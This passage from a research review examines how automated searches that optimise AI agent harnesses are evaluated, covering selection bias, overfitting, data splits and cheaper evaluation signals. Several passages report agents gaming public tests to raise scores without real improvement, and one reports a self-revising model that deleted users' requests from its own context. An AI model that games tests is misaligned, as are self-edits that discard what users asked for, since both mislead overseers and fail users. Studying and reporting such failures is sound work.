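The simulations show that selection among edits with no average benefit could produce the observed scores. They do not prove that the scores came about this way. A rough match is not surprising, because the variation between edits, the share of working agents and the noise all came from the runs that the simulations were meant to explain. The range for the full method is also so wide that many other results would have fitted. A search in which the editor's skill mattered could have followed the same curve.

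The run without an archive did not select agents by score, so it puts an upper limit on that skill. Its best score in 80 iterations was 23.3%, up from 20.0% at the start. According to simulations by He, this result rules out an average gain of more than about half a percentage point per edit, but not a smaller gain.

He also looked for signs that better agents make better edits, which is the main hope behind self-improvement. The gain from an edit did not grow with the parent's score, and it shrank in later generations. But the share of edits that produced a working agent rose from 43% in the first half of the SWE-bench run to 55% in the second. When the starting agent did all the editing, the share fell from 42% to 23%, perhaps because the agents it edited became less and less like it. This advantage of self-editing can't grow for long, since the share cannot exceed 100%.

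### When feedback did guide the edits

In He's own experiments, the editor saw a failed question together with its correct answer, and this feedback had an effect. In the first experiment, the small open model Qwen3-4B revised its own instructions for answering reasoning questions. With the revised instructions, it solved the question that had prompted the revision 52% of the time, compared with 27% for the other questions it had failed.

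The revisions fixed 28% of the failures but broke 31% of the correct answers. Because there were far more correct answers to begin with, overall accuracy fell by 19 points on average. Many answers broke because the editor had rewritten the line that controlled their length and format, so the model ran out of space or left out the final answer line.

He then planted false rules in the instructions, including one to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten. Now the revisions raised accuracy by 5.4 points on average, and 21 of 28 beat their parent. One bad rule caused many failures, so finding it through a single question could fix many others.

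A second study kept the target question the same and varied the feedback. Qwen3-4B's repair rate was 20 points higher when it saw the failure on that question than when it saw another failure from the same category. For Phi-4-mini, a model of similar size, the difference was 7 points and could have been chance. In a third setting, where the agent wrote programs to query a shop's database, seeing another failure of the same kind was just as useful as seeing the target failure. The two usually had the same cause, such as a helper function that read only the first page of orders.

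Repeating the revision helped only when there was a shared fault to find. Over eight steps, accuracy on new questions rose by 14.5 points when the instructions contained the false rounding rule and by 0.4 points when they did not. GEPA, with a similar budget, gained 14.4 points with the rule and lost 0.3 without it. These experiments used small models and artificial faults, so the sizes of the gains may not carry over to a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine. But the results show that feedback can direct an edit, and that a well-directed edit can still lower the overall score.

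### Keeping a record of faults

When one fault causes many failures, a meta agent needs to recognise it across several logs and remember which repairs it has tried. Jiang and colleagues argue that the usual archive makes this difficult because it files all evidence under the agent design it came from. ADIAS adds a second record, organised by fault. Each entry describes a recurring failure, gives its priority, points to examples in the logs, and lists every attempted repair with its result.

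Each fault is marked active while the failure keeps occurring, tentatively fixed once the failure disappears, and confirmed fixed if the failure is absent for two consecutive evaluations. If the failure recurs, the fault is marked regressed.

In each iteration, a diagnostic agent studies the latest logs and reports failures without suggesting repairs. The program matches the report to faults already on record or adds new ones. Another model picks a few faults to work on, then picks the design that has made the most useful progress on them, even if another design scores higher. It changes at most three components of that design.

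In the crafting game TextCraft, the agent typed "get quartz" where the game expected "get 1 quartz". A version of ADIAS with an ordinary archive kept returning to two high-scoring designs and trying new prompts and ways of choosing commands, but never identified the missing number. The full version recognised that commands kept failing, added a step to correct their format, and moved on to other faults.

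After 10 iterations, ADIAS averaged 88.8 on three benchmarks, which covered customer service, simulated household tasks and TextCraft. Jiang and colleagues also tested versions with one part removed or replaced:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full ADIAS | 88.8 |
| Always edits the best-scoring design | 73.8 |
| No initial search for public information | 72.9 |
| No diagnosis of the logs after each round | 72.5 |
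| Always edits the latest design | 54.5 |
| Ordinary archive instead of the record of faults | 52.7 |

The version with an ordinary archive had the code, scores, logs and diagnostic reports of every earlier design. On the customer service tasks, it used 7.7 million tokens to design agents, nearly as many as the full version's 8.1 million. Its low score therefore seems to come from how it stored the evidence.

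One reason to doubt this conclusion somewhat is that ADIAS searches for public descriptions of the task, common failures and useful strategies before its first iteration. ADIAS led its strongest rival on these three benchmarks, a descendant of the Darwin Gödel Machine, by 20.5 points with this search and by 4.7 points without it. Most of its advantage over that rival therefore depended on information gathered before the iterations began.

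Chance may also have affected the score of the version with an ordinary archive, because Jiang and colleagues repeated the search only for the complete methods. Over three searches on the household tasks, the full version averaged 93.3 with a standard deviation of 1.3, while Meta-Harness averaged 54.7 with a standard deviation of 19.2. The version with an ordinary archive works much like Meta-Harness, so a second search with it might have given a very different score.

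The result also seems to conflict with Meta-Harness's ablation, in which access to full logs greatly improved the designs. The difference may be due to the models. Meta-Harness used Claude Opus 4.6 to explore the archive, while most of the ADIAS experiments used the cheaper DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When Jiang and colleagues switched to GLM-5.2 on the customer service tasks, Meta-Harness's score rose from 43.8 to 78.1. ADIAS still did better, at 90.6, but organising the evidence apparently matters less with a stronger model.

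### Where the curves flatten

AFlow's searches kept using tokens after the useful changes had run out. Wang, Xu and colleagues plotted each new workflow's test score against the total tokens used for evaluation up to that point. They did this on four benchmarks, where a whole search used between about one million and a hundred million tokens. Test scores rose early, then barely improved or even fell.

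The best workflows from a finished search also had similar test scores. On GSM8K, the workflow with the best validation score reached 96.6% on the test questions, and the top five averaged 95.9%. The scores were 90.3% and 89.8% on DROP, and 99.2% and 98.2% on HumanEval. When Wang, Xu and colleagues ranked the five on each question, giving tied workflows the same rank, all five had an average rank close to first.

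This is partly because the benchmarks were too easy. If all five workflows solve nearly every question, they will almost always tie, and further search can't separate them. On MATH, where scores had more room to differ, the winner scored 82.9% and the top five averaged 79.8%. Together, the five workflows solved 87.0% of the MATH questions at least once, while five runs of the winner solved 83.4%. The other workflows could therefore solve some questions that the winner usually missed, but the winner's score alone doesn't show this.

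When scores stop improving depends on the task. *MemoHarness* (2026) tracked one method on several benchmarks. On financial analysis, the score rose from 42.5% to a peak of 65.0% around the eighth and ninth iterations, so stopping after three would have missed much of the improvement. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, scores stayed between 91.2% and 95.0% from the start, so nine iterations brought little improvement.

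Late iterations can also raise a score without improving the design in any interesting way. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Opus 5 improved a harness for answering questions about company documents. The model's last three changes raised the number of parallel attempts at each question from three to four, then five, then six. Each change used more computing per question and required little insight into why the agent failed.

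### How to divide a fixed budget

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, offer practical advice on when to stop and what to pay for. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the meta agent to adapt harnesses for three small models on seven business tasks, such as approving budgets and auditing attendance. They gave each search $20, because progress in early trials had levelled off by then. Their budget for a search with T iterations is

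B = Σₜ (aₜ + eₜ), for t = 1 to T

where aₜ is the cost of analysing failures in iteration t, and eₜ is the cost of evaluating the new design. A fixed budget can pay for deeper analysis, more thorough evaluation or more iterations, but an increase in one leaves less for the others.

Yang and colleagues mainly advise getting the analysis right first, since neither testing nor repetition can fix a search that proposes bad designs. The meta agent did better with raw logs than with logs tidied for readability, because tidying sometimes removed useful details. A cheaper meta agent allowed more iterations, but its weaker diagnoses and edits outweighed the benefit. They also recommend keeping a memory of past attempts, because without one the meta agent keeps rediscovering similar repairs.

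Ursekar and colleagues compared five leading models as meta agents, and their results appear to contradict this. Models that made broader and larger edits achieved larger gains, but models that inspected the logs in detail did not. All five had access to the logs, so accurate logs may still be valuable even if reading more of them soon stops helping. Better models may also simply make bolder edits, so the finding is no reason to require large edits from every meta agent.

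Yang and colleagues also advise running several independent searches instead of one long one. They present this as a lesson from development, but report no experiment comparing the two with equal resources. Extra searches help more when results vary more. If final scores have a standard deviation of 19 points, as Meta-Harness had on the household tasks, the best of three searches would beat the average by about 16 points. With ADIAS's standard deviation of 1.3, the gain would be about one point. These figures assume that validation scores identify the best result and that each search runs long enough to reach its plateau.

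Results can also vary little between searches when a method finds no improvement. *AutoSaddler* (2026), which presents another harness optimiser, reports two Meta-Harness searches on a benchmark for digital assistants. The resulting agents scored 51.5% and 51.2%, about the same as the original agent. Agents from two searches with AutoSaddler's own method scored 60.7% and 58.6%. The paper's main comparisons use a single search per method, because a full search costs much more than another round of testing.

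Separate searches may also repeat each other, as happened when Zhou and colleagues restarted their search for navigation agents. Restarts are more likely to help if something differs between them, such as the seed agent, the validation tasks or the meta agent's model. It would be sensible to run two or three short searches first, then extend one only if the average score of its new designs is still rising. The average is more informative than the best score, which tends to rise through selection and luck alone.

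### When further iterations are likely to help

Further iterations help most when the current harness is weak and its faults affect many tasks. Ursekar and colleagues found that all five models improved weak starting harnesses far more than strong ones. A steep improvement curve may therefore reflect the starting point more than the method, since a search from a crude harness can make large gains by rediscovering standard practice.

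Repetitive work suits these searches because a single repair can help on many cases. Yang and colleagues made versions of two office tasks that contained fewer or more kinds of procedure. The optimised agents averaged 89.1% on the least varied versions and 68.0% on the most varied. Across all seven tasks, final scores tended to be lower when tool use differed more from one case to the next.

The model running the harness also has to be good enough to benefit from the search. The smallest model in that study, Ministral 3 8B, scored zero on stock monitoring and anomaly detection both before and after the search. Gemma 4 26B rose from 5.0% to 58.9% on stock monitoring and from 5.0% to 99.4% on anomaly detection. The optimiser and its budget were the same for both models, so the difference came from how well each model could use the resulting harness.

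In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) optimised a harness for Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA and found both a fault that a new harness can remove and a limit that it can't. The original harness often repeated the question as its second search query. On a question about the producer of the film *Blow Out*, it never found the page on that producer, George Litto, in 128 attempts. An optimised harness searched for the name it had just found, reached the page in 125 attempts and answered correctly in 122.

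Some of the 40 designs from one search matched or beat the larger Qwen3-32B with the original harness on easy and medium questions, but none matched it on hard questions, however many attempts they had. More iterations might have produced one that did, but 40 failures suggest that the smaller model was the limit.

More iterations look promising on long tasks with frequent, detailed feedback, because the agent can revise its harness while it is still working. *BOXBOX* (2026) gave agents four hours per task to speed up a program. Harnesses optimised beforehand did not reliably improve the result. In the last two hours, the speedup grew from 1.41 to 1.44 times with a fixed harness, and from 1.53 to 1.70 times when the agent could revise its harness during the task.

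Wang, Zhu and colleagues found a larger effect on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. With Claude Opus 4.8 and a budget of 2,000 actions, revising the harness during play raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5. The agent wrote tools for the game it was playing, including one that compared successive screens. Such tools may be of little use in a different game, so these gains show that more iterations help on one task, but not whether the resulting harness would help on the next.

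## How much task data does a search need?

A search needs external data to produce an agent that works on new tasks. External data means tasks supplied from outside the search, usually with known answers. The search uses these tasks to guide the meta agent's proposals and to choose the final agent.

Selecting among candidate agents usually takes far more data than guiding changes to them, because one log can reveal a fault, while a score on a few tasks depends heavily on chance. TextGrad and GEPA therefore spent most of their runs on validation.

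Many searches use a single set of tasks for both jobs, which inflates the winner's score. Part of the inflation is selection bias, because picking the highest scorer favors agents that got lucky on those tasks. This happens even if the meta agent never sees a task.

### How far luck lifts the winner

If a design solves a share p of all tasks, its score on n random tasks has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At 50% accuracy on 128 questions, the number Hu and colleagues used for each of three benchmarks, the standard error is 4.4 percentage points.

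Suppose a search produces 30 designs that all truly solve half of the tasks, and the errors in their measured scores are independent. The highest of 30 random draws from a bell curve is about two standard errors above the average, so the top-scoring design will appear about 9 points better than it is. Its score will fall back to 50% on new tasks.

In practice the lift is usually smaller, because all the designs answer the same questions. If the set has too many easy questions, every score rises together and the ranking stays the same. Only luck that differs between designs favours the winner. Suppose every design solves half of the questions 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The differing luck then has a standard error of 2.7 points and raises the top score among 30 designs by 5.4 points. The shared luck shifts every score in the search up or down together by about 3.5 points.

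For the same reason, running 20 questions five times, as Hu and colleagues did for ARC, gives a less precise score than running 100 different questions once. With the same mix of easy and hard questions, one run of 20 questions has a standard error of 11.2 points. Five runs reduce it to 9.4, about the same as one run of 28 different questions, whereas 100 different questions would reduce it to 5.0.

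Repeated runs are more useful for guiding proposals. *ParetoSaddler* (2026), which optimises harnesses for quality and cost, runs its candidates several times on the same tasks. If the agent fails a task in every run, that suggests a systematic fault. If it passes only sometimes, the meta agent can compare a success with a failure on the same task.

Random variation between runs can also cause selection bias on its own. *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (2026) gives an example from a related field, in which agents tuned networks that solve a physics equation. The researchers picked one configuration for its low error on a conserved quantity, then retrained it ten times, and all ten errors were higher than the original. A second configuration, picked on a different measure, had an original error close to its average over ten retrainings.

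### Is a lower test score a sign of overfitting?

El and colleagues report both scores for each winning design. These are the averages over three searches in which the meta agent saw the best seven designs so far:

| Benchmark | Validation score | Test score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 74.4 | 73.2 | 1.2 |
| MGSM | 56.5 | 53.5 | 3.0 |
| MMLU | 76.6 | 65.8 | 10.8 |
| GPQA | 33.8 | 28.5 | 5.3 |

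The meta agent reads only code and overall scores, so it had little opportunity to fit its designs to the MMLU questions, even though the drop on MMLU looks like severe overfitting. The MMLU score still fell from 76.3 to 67.8 when the meta agent saw only the seed agents and so received no feedback on its own designs.

Selection bias must account for some of the drop. But the score fell by only 1.2 points on DROP, where the searches also picked a winner from 30 new designs using 128 questions. Harder test questions probably also contributed to the drop on MMLU. For an agent that solves 70% of all questions, the difference between its scores on a random set of 128 questions and a random set of 200 has a standard error of about 5 points.

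The seed agents can serve as a check, because people wrote them before the search began. The best seed scored 62.8 on the MMLU test questions. If it scored about 73 on the validation questions, those questions were easier, and the winner's small advantage over it was about the same on both sets. If it scored about 63 on both, the winner's advantage shrank from nearly 14 points on the validation questions to 3 on the test questions. El and colleagues give the seeds' test scores as numbers but show their validation scores only as a line on a graph, so readers can't tell from the tables which happened.

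Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessCompass*, did report the starting agent's score on both sets. They used 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified for the search and kept the other 450 out of it. They compared their own method with the one from *Agentic Harness Engineering*, using GPT-5.4 throughout:

| Harness | 50 search tasks | 450 other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 54.0 | 51.6 |
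| *Agentic Harness Engineering*, 20 rounds | 63.0 | 54.7 |
| HarnessCompass, 5 rounds | 66.0 | 60.4 |
| HarnessCompass without its merging step, 12 rounds | 66.0 | 55.8 |

The older method gained 9.0 points on the tasks used in the search but 3.1 on the others, so about two thirds of its apparent improvement did not carry over. HarnessCompass gained 12.0 points on the tasks used in the search and 8.8 on the others. Differences in difficulty cannot explain much of these gaps, because the starting harness did about equally well on both sets.

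HarnessCompass rejects any edit that names a particular task, test or private part of the code under repair, and any rule that responds to words found only in certain tasks. With this restriction alone, the scores were 62.0 and 58.4. The full method also edits two groups of components separately, then merges the useful changes. Without the merging step, the harness scored the same on the 50 search tasks but 4.6 points lower on the others, so the search tasks alone could not have shown that merging helped.

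If two harnesses disagree on a fifth of the tasks, the difference between their scores on 450 tasks has a standard error of about 2 points. The 8.8-point gain is far too large to be due to chance, but the 3.1-point gain might be due to chance. HarnessCompass also showed some sign of overfitting. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues ran its harness with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the score rose by 8.0 points on the 50 search tasks and 3.4 on the others. Some edits may have suited the search tasks in particular, though 8 points is only four of those tasks.

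### Searching and testing on the same tasks

The best-known evidence against such searches comes from Wang, Zhu and colleagues, who split Terminal-Bench 2.1 and found that the average test score was 63.2 both before and after the search. The score rose by 1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, stayed level with GPT-5.4 and fell by 1.4 with GPT-5.4 mini. They conclude that the method is prone to severe overfitting.

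Their figures support a weaker conclusion. When they searched and tested on all 89 tasks, the average score on a single attempt rose only from 67.6 to 69.7, so there was little apparent gain to lose. The separate test had only 34 tasks, each worth 2.9 points, so it could easily have missed a two-point improvement, although its result does make a large improvement unlikely.

Meta-Harness searched and tested on the same 89 tasks, as did Miyai, Aizawa and Yamasaki (2026) in *Task-CoEvolve*. They argue that the benchmark is so small and expensive that setting tasks aside would weaken the search. This is a reasonable way to find a harness for those 89 tasks, but it doesn't show how well the harness would do on new tasks.

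Zhou (2026), in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, evolves harnesses for text-based games and measures improvement on seen tasks separately from generalisation to unseen ones. Searches on full sets of tasks produced gains of 15 to 39 points on those same tasks across four games. For another game, Zhou kept 20% of the tasks unseen, and the best test scores on two of its task suites were 98% and 100%. The large gains and the evidence of generalisation therefore come from different games.

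### How much data the main methods used

| Method and benchmark | Tasks in the search | Standard error at 50%, one run | Separate test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search, ARC | 20, five runs each | 11.2 points | 60 |
| Meta Agent Search, GPQA | 32, five runs each | 8.8 points | 166 |
| Meta Agent Search, other benchmarks | 128 | 4.4 points | 800 |
| AFlow | A fifth of those available, then trimmed, five runs each | Varies | The other four fifths |
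| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | 10 to 200 per agent | 15.8 to 3.5 points | None |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot | 10 to 60 per agent | 15.8 to 6.5 points | The full benchmark, which includes the search tasks |
| Meta-Harness, text classification | 130 | 4.4 points | 412 |
| Meta-Harness, mathematics | 250 | 3.2 points | 200 |
| Meta-Harness, Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 5.3 points | None |

The text-classification figures are from Miyai and colleagues' rerun of Meta-Harness. AIWaves did not report how many examples agent symbolic learning used.

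No method in the table can reliably detect a gain of one or two points by testing a new design once. An AFlow search can also use very few tasks. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (Cadet, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,701 AFlow searches on logic puzzles, with 20 puzzles per search. The study looked for features that good workflows share, and could pool results from 28,568 workflows. A single search for one good workflow cannot average out the noise in this way.

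### Changing the validation tasks during the search

Many validation tasks don't help separate good designs from bad ones. In one of Miyai and colleagues' searches on text classification, both starting harnesses failed 74 of the 130 questions and both solved 34, so only 22 distinguished them. After 20 iterations, 103 questions had either never been solved or been solved in more than two thirds of attempts.

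Task-CoEvolve therefore tests each new design on a small subset of tasks that changes from one iteration to the next. If earlier designs solved a task with frequency p, it weights the task by p(1 − p), which is highest when half of them succeeded. It adds a bonus for tasks with few results and keeps a small weight on tasks that no design has solved, because a later design might solve them.

Raw scores on different subsets are not comparable, since one subset may be harder than another. On text classification, the program corrects for this by dividing each result by the task's probability of selection. Suppose a design fails two disputed tasks, each with a 50% chance of selection, and solves one easy task with a 10% chance. Its raw score is 33%. The three results get weights of 2, 2 and 10, since the easy task represents many similar ones. The corrected estimate is 10/14, or 71%.

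The correction can produce large errors with so few tasks. In one Terminal-Bench run, a design that solved only one of three tasks received an estimate of 85.9%. For that benchmark, Miyai and colleagues switched to a formula that starts from each task's past success rate and adjusts only for unexpected results.

The table shows test accuracy on text classification, averaged over three searches. Testing every design on all 130 questions gave 48.6%, and the better of the two starting harnesses scored 41.6%.

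| Validation tasks for each design | 20% of the set | 7% of the set |
|---|---|---|
| The same subset throughout | 47.2 | 45.2 |
| A new random subset each iteration | 48.2 | 47.0 |
| Task-CoEvolve | 49.3 | 47.6 |

Task-CoEvolve did about as well as full testing with a fifth of the evaluations. Its lead over full testing could be chance, since the spread between searches was 0.8 points. Changing the subset of tasks at random accounted for about half of its advantage over a fixed subset, so keeping the same small subset seems to be a mistake.

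Miyai and colleagues also tested all 60 designs from a search on the full validation set, to see how well the search's estimates had ranked them. With 20% of the tasks, the correlation between the estimated and full rankings was 0.62, and the chosen design came 12th, scoring 51.3% against 54.7% for the best. With 7%, the correlation was only 0.13, so it was partly luck that the chosen design came 10th. The search could still improve on its starting point, presumably because many of the proposed designs were better than the original harness.

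### Searching without a validation set

A search can also accept each change based on the meta agent's own tests, without validating it separately. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) tried this on a related problem in *EnvOpt*. They kept the harness fixed and let a coding agent reorganise the files, databases and tools that another agent works with, mainly to reduce that agent's costs. Each step used a new batch of typically 20 tasks without answers. They used a separate validation set with graders only to decide when to stop.

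Across five benchmarks, Li and colleagues found it "generally safe" to run three steps without validation, but they call this an empirical observation and still recommend validating. Within each step of EnvOpt, the coding agent tries several changes and tests them itself, so three steps are not equivalent to three iterations of Meta Agent Search.

One of the paper's examples shows how a flaw can persist. On a data-engineering benchmark, the coding agent wrote a program in step 1 that split database commands at every semicolon, including semicolons inside quoted text. The flaw remained hidden until step 5. The working agent could not tell that the program had corrupted its command, so it treated the error as its own and used more tokens redoing the work. Validation ran after every step but compared each version only with the one before. In step 1 the other savings presumably outweighed the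 damage, and every later version contained the same flaw.

New tasks exposed another error sooner. In step 2 of a search on a code repository, the coding agent added a test that rejected fixes containing a certain piece of code. The test worked on that step's tasks but rejected some correct fixes in the next batch.

The risk is greater with a weak model. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) had models revise the harness they were running in, using 300 tasks from five benchmarks. The program used each task once and accepted any new version that ran. After five iterations, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on separate test tasks had risen by about 5 points, while GPT-5.6 Luna's had fallen by 9.2. Luna had added a step that deleted old parts of the conversation, sometimes including the user's requests. This made runs longer, and Luna treated the extra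 length as pointless repetition and deleted even more. Comparing each version with the original harness on a modest validation set would probably have caught a loss this large.

A few familiar tasks are not enough for such a check. In a later stage, Xu reran 20 tasks that the model had already solved, spread evenly across the five benchmarks. The final update still made one category of GAIA2 tasks impossible, and the GAIA2 score fell from 47 to 38. None of the 20 tasks belonged to that category. With about four tasks per benchmark, a category that makes up a quarter of a benchmark would be missing from the sample about a third of the time.

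### Do repeated searches agree?

Knowing how much a single agent's score varies helps when comparing two searches. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark that asks coding agents to build or improve other agents, evaluated its unchanged starting agents four or five times. The standard deviation of their scores ranged from 4.5 on customer-service tasks to 20.8 on PinchBench. It was 14.5 on Terminal-Bench, so a single before-and-after comparison in that set-up could show a 15-point gain even if the agent had not improved.

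Xu's three searches with GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 60.7, 61.0 and 60.2 on the test tasks. Scores on individual benchmarks varied much more between searches, with standard deviations of 2.9 to 5.1 points. If those variations were independent, the standard deviation of the overall averages would be about 1.7 points, but it was only 0.4. The close agreement between the averages is therefore partly luck, although all three searches beat the starting harness by more than 4.5 points.

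Agents with similar average scores can also succeed on different tasks. When Jiang and colleagues repeated their searches on household tasks, three agents from a descendant of the Darwin Gödel Machine averaged 71.6%, with a standard deviation of only 3.3 points. On 93.3% of the tasks, at least one of the three agents succeeded, but all three succeeded on only 46.3%. The searches seem to have produced agents with different strengths, though some of the difference must come from randomness in the runs. For ADIAS, the figures were 98.5% and 86.6%, so its agents succeeded on mostly the same tasks.

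*AutoSaddler* repeated its searches once and tested each agent three times on 112 tasks. Two searches with GEPA produced agents that scored 47.9% and 50.6%, both below the original agent's 51.5%. Kim and colleagues ran three searches on each of three benchmarks and found that the gain varied, but they note that their measure of spread also includes noise from testing.

Workflows from one search are related, so they are not independent evidence about the method. Cadet and colleagues therefore put all the workflows from each search in either the training data or the test data. At each difficulty level, the test searches used the same 20 puzzles as the training searches, so the findings hold for new searches but not necessarily for new puzzles.

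### What a sound data split looks like

A sound split has one set of tasks to guide the proposals, a second to select the winner and a third to test it. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *SoL-Pi*, which searched for a harness that uses fewer tokens. They used 535 tasks to develop changes. Of the 51 public tasks in the EdgeBench benchmark, they used 11 to accept or reject finished candidates and reserved 40 for the final test. They set the measures and acceptable losses in advance, and discarded any candidate that failed instead of repairing it.

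Their reporting partly undid this separation. The main comparison covers all 51 tasks, including the 11 used to decide which changes to accept. One of the two harnesses they highlight contains the single change that scored highest on EdgeBench, so selection bias may have inflated its lead over the original harness, 47.2 to 44.8. The version with all the accepted changes, which they had chosen beforehand, scored 42.0 at about two thirds of the cost.

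The tasks that guide the search can be the easiest data to supply. EnvOpt worked with about 20 new tasks per step, without answers, and for two benchmarks a language model wrote the tasks. Graded tasks, which are scarce, can then be saved for selection and testing. On one office benchmark, Li and colleagues assigned 96 tasks to validation and 200 to the final test. Even 200 tasks are few for detecting small gains. If the old and new agents' results differ on a fifth of the tasks, the test needs about 320 tasks for a 5-point gain to equal two standard errors.

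Researchers should also run the original agent on the validation and test sets, so that they don't mistake a difference in difficulty for overfitting. When a benchmark has only 89 tasks, they can run several searches, each with a different part held out, and combine the held-out results. This takes more compute than one search, but it uses every task for testing and lets researchers see how much the searches differ.

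## What can replace a full evaluation on labelled tasks?

Tasks with known answers are scarce, and running every design on them is expensive, so researchers have tried to guide searches with signals that cost less or don't need known answers. The table starts with the signal that needs the most input from outside the search.

| Evaluation signal | What it requires | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
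| Score against known answers | An answer for every task, and a run on each | Why an attempt failed, and whether a right answer came from sound work |
| Program tests | Tests that someone has written, and a run | Any fault that the tests do not exercise |
| Execution logs | A run | Whether the result was correct, unless an error shows it |
| A model's judgement | A run, and a model that can recognise good work | Mistakes that the judging model would make itself |
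| Prediction | Usually the results of earlier designs, but no run | Anything that shows only when the design runs |

### Answers, tests and logs

An answer key can help locate errors as well as score attempts. In *HarnessEvolve* (2026), the agent attempts each training task twice, first normally and then with the correct answer in view. The second attempt produces a reference log that reaches the right answer, and the optimiser can use this log to find where the first attempt went wrong. However, an agent that already has the answer may take steps that make sense only in hindsight.

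Program tests check what a program does, so one set of tests can grade any number of solutions. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) measured how often a program improves on such tests without getting better at its actual task. Agents repeatedly revised programs using a public set of evaluations, while the researchers withheld a more realistic set. The public score rose without any real gain in 73.8% of optimisations on KernelBench, which covers programs for graphics processors, and in 46.8% on ALE-Bench, which covers algorithm design. This share grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The agents were improving programs rather than harnesses, so the rates may differ in a harness search, although it uses the same loop of revising and testing.

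Every run produces logs without extra work. They greatly improved the designs in Meta-Harness's ablation, but the method still used scores to choose the best harness. Some methods now try to do without scores. *Federation over Harness* (2026) revises harnesses based on agents' own reflections on their logs, and allows only checks that don't need a known correct answer, such as running code to see whether it crashes.

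Such reflections can easily be wrong. *VERSE* (2026) describes an attempt to let Meta-Harness's optimiser revise its own prompts, tools and notes after each round. The optimiser filled them with lessons it had never tested, and no later round beat the initial harness on validation. *VERSE* addresses this by running checks that show which lessons hold.

### Designing for one question, with a model as judge

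A language model can also judge an attempt without an answer key, as in the unsupervised mode of agent symbolic learning. Two later methods use these judgements to design a new agent for every question, so they need no validation set.

*MAS-ZERO* (Ke, Xu and colleagues, 2025) first runs four standard agents on the question, including self-consistency and Self-Refine. A meta agent then divides the question into subtasks and assigns a small workflow to each. After running this design, it reads the intermediate outputs and judges whether each workflow could solve its subtask and whether the subtasks cover the whole question. It designs and criticises five agents in this way. Finally, it ranks all nine answers by how often each occurs, discards invalid ones and picks one of the rest.

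With GPT-4o in every role, MAS-ZERO averaged 42.0% on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, compared with 33.9% for AFlow. The mathematics test had only 24 problems, so MAS-ZERO's 12.5-point lead on that test is a difference of three problems.

Most of the gain depended on the final choice. When Ke and colleagues took the answer from the last design instead, the average fell to 20.3%, below the 27.1% for a single chain-of-thought answer, so five rounds of criticism had not reliably produced a good agent. Writing three critiques and choosing the best also lowered the average, to 31.8%.

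They also tried a perfect checker, which used the answer key to pick a correct answer whenever one of the nine was correct. The score on the science questions rose to nearly 95%, which they take as evidence that better checking could bring large gains. But these questions have four options, and nine random guesses would include the right one about 92% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of how much a realistic checker could add.

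On Frames, a benchmark that requires web searches, MAS-ZERO scored 65.2%, while the debate agent it started from scored 70.5%. Ke and colleagues suspect that the judge missed errors because retrieved text seemed to support them.

*HierFlow* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) runs each piece of a design before a model judges it. It divides a question into subtasks and searches for a small program to solve each one. It runs every candidate program on the output of earlier subtasks or, if there is none, on invented input in the right format. Any program that crashes fails immediately, and a model scores the rest on correctness, format, reliability and usefulness. If at least half the programs for a subtask crash, or the scores vary too much, HierFlow divides the question differently.

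With GPT-4o mini, HierFlow averaged 78.7% on five benchmarks, compared with 77.4% for MaAS, the best method that needed training data. On MATH, the judge's decision to accept or reject a program matched whether the final answer was correct 85.8% of the time (86.3% with real inputs and 81.6% with invented ones). That is better than accepting every program, which would have matched only about half the time because HierFlow solved 53.7% of these problems.

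Li, Liu and colleagues also replaced the judge with models from two other companies, and accuracy changed by less than a point. The method is therefore unlikely to depend on one judge's quirks, but all three models may miss some of the same errors.

### SCALE

Wang, Xu and colleagues developed SCALE to replace most of the evaluation in AFlow with predictions. It works as follows:

1. AFlow runs normally for a few rounds, testing each workflow on the full validation set.
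2. From then on, the model that writes a workflow also predicts what share of the dataset it will solve. A separate prompt supplies the code, some sample tasks and the model's earlier predictions beside the actual scores.
3. The program runs the workflow on 1–3% of the validation tasks. It draws them from groups of easier and harder tasks, based on results from the first rounds.
4. It combines the prediction p with the score f from these few runs.

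The combined score is

ŝ = (1 − α) · p + α · f

If p and f differ by no more than a tolerance τ, then α is zero and the prediction stands. Otherwise

α = ψ · |p − f| / τ

up to a fixed maximum, where ψ is the share of the validation set that the program ran. Suppose the prediction is 90%, the few runs give 60%, and ψ is 2%. With a tolerance of 1 point, α is 0.6 and the combined score is 72%. With a tolerance of 10 points, α is only 0.06 and the score is 88%. The tolerance therefore largely determines how much the real runs count.

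On six benchmarks, SCALE used 54% to 83% fewer tokens than AFlow and lost an average of 0.61 percentage points on the test questions. The largest loss was 1.3 points, on DROP, and on MBPP it gained 0.6. To see how this was possible, Wang, Xu and colleagues compared several cheap signals with the full validation scores of every workflow in an AFlow search:

| Signal | Correlation with full score | Mean error |
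|---|---|---|
| Model's stated confidence | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| Prediction alone | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Few runs alone | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| SCALE's combination | 0.52 | 0.16 |

The prediction alone has the smallest error because it gets the general level right, but it is almost useless for choosing between workflows. Adding the few runs triples the error, to 16 percentage points, but provides nearly all the information about how the workflows rank.

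Scores from the few runs alone rank workflows even better, but searches guided only by those scores averaged 86.6% on the test questions, compared with 88.8% for SCALE and 89.4% for AFlow. The small sample is one likely reason. HumanEval has about 33 validation problems under AFlow's split, so a 3% sample is a single problem. A workflow that happens to solve it scores 100% and outranks a better one that scored 95% on the full set. Blending in the prediction makes such extreme scores less common. Chance differences between searches may also explain part of the gap.

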